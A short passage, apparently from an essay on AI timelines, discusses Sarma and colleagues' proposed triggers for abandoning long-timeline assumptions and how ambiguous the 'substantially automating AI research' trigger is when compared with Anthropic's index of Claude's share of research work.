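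Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observations would change one's mind. Their triggers for abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second trigger is hard to apply because "substantially" could mean either doing much of the work or being in charge of it. On Anthropic's index, the share of research and development that Claude leads is about halfway to the threshold, but the share in which it does at least large parts of the task is far past it.
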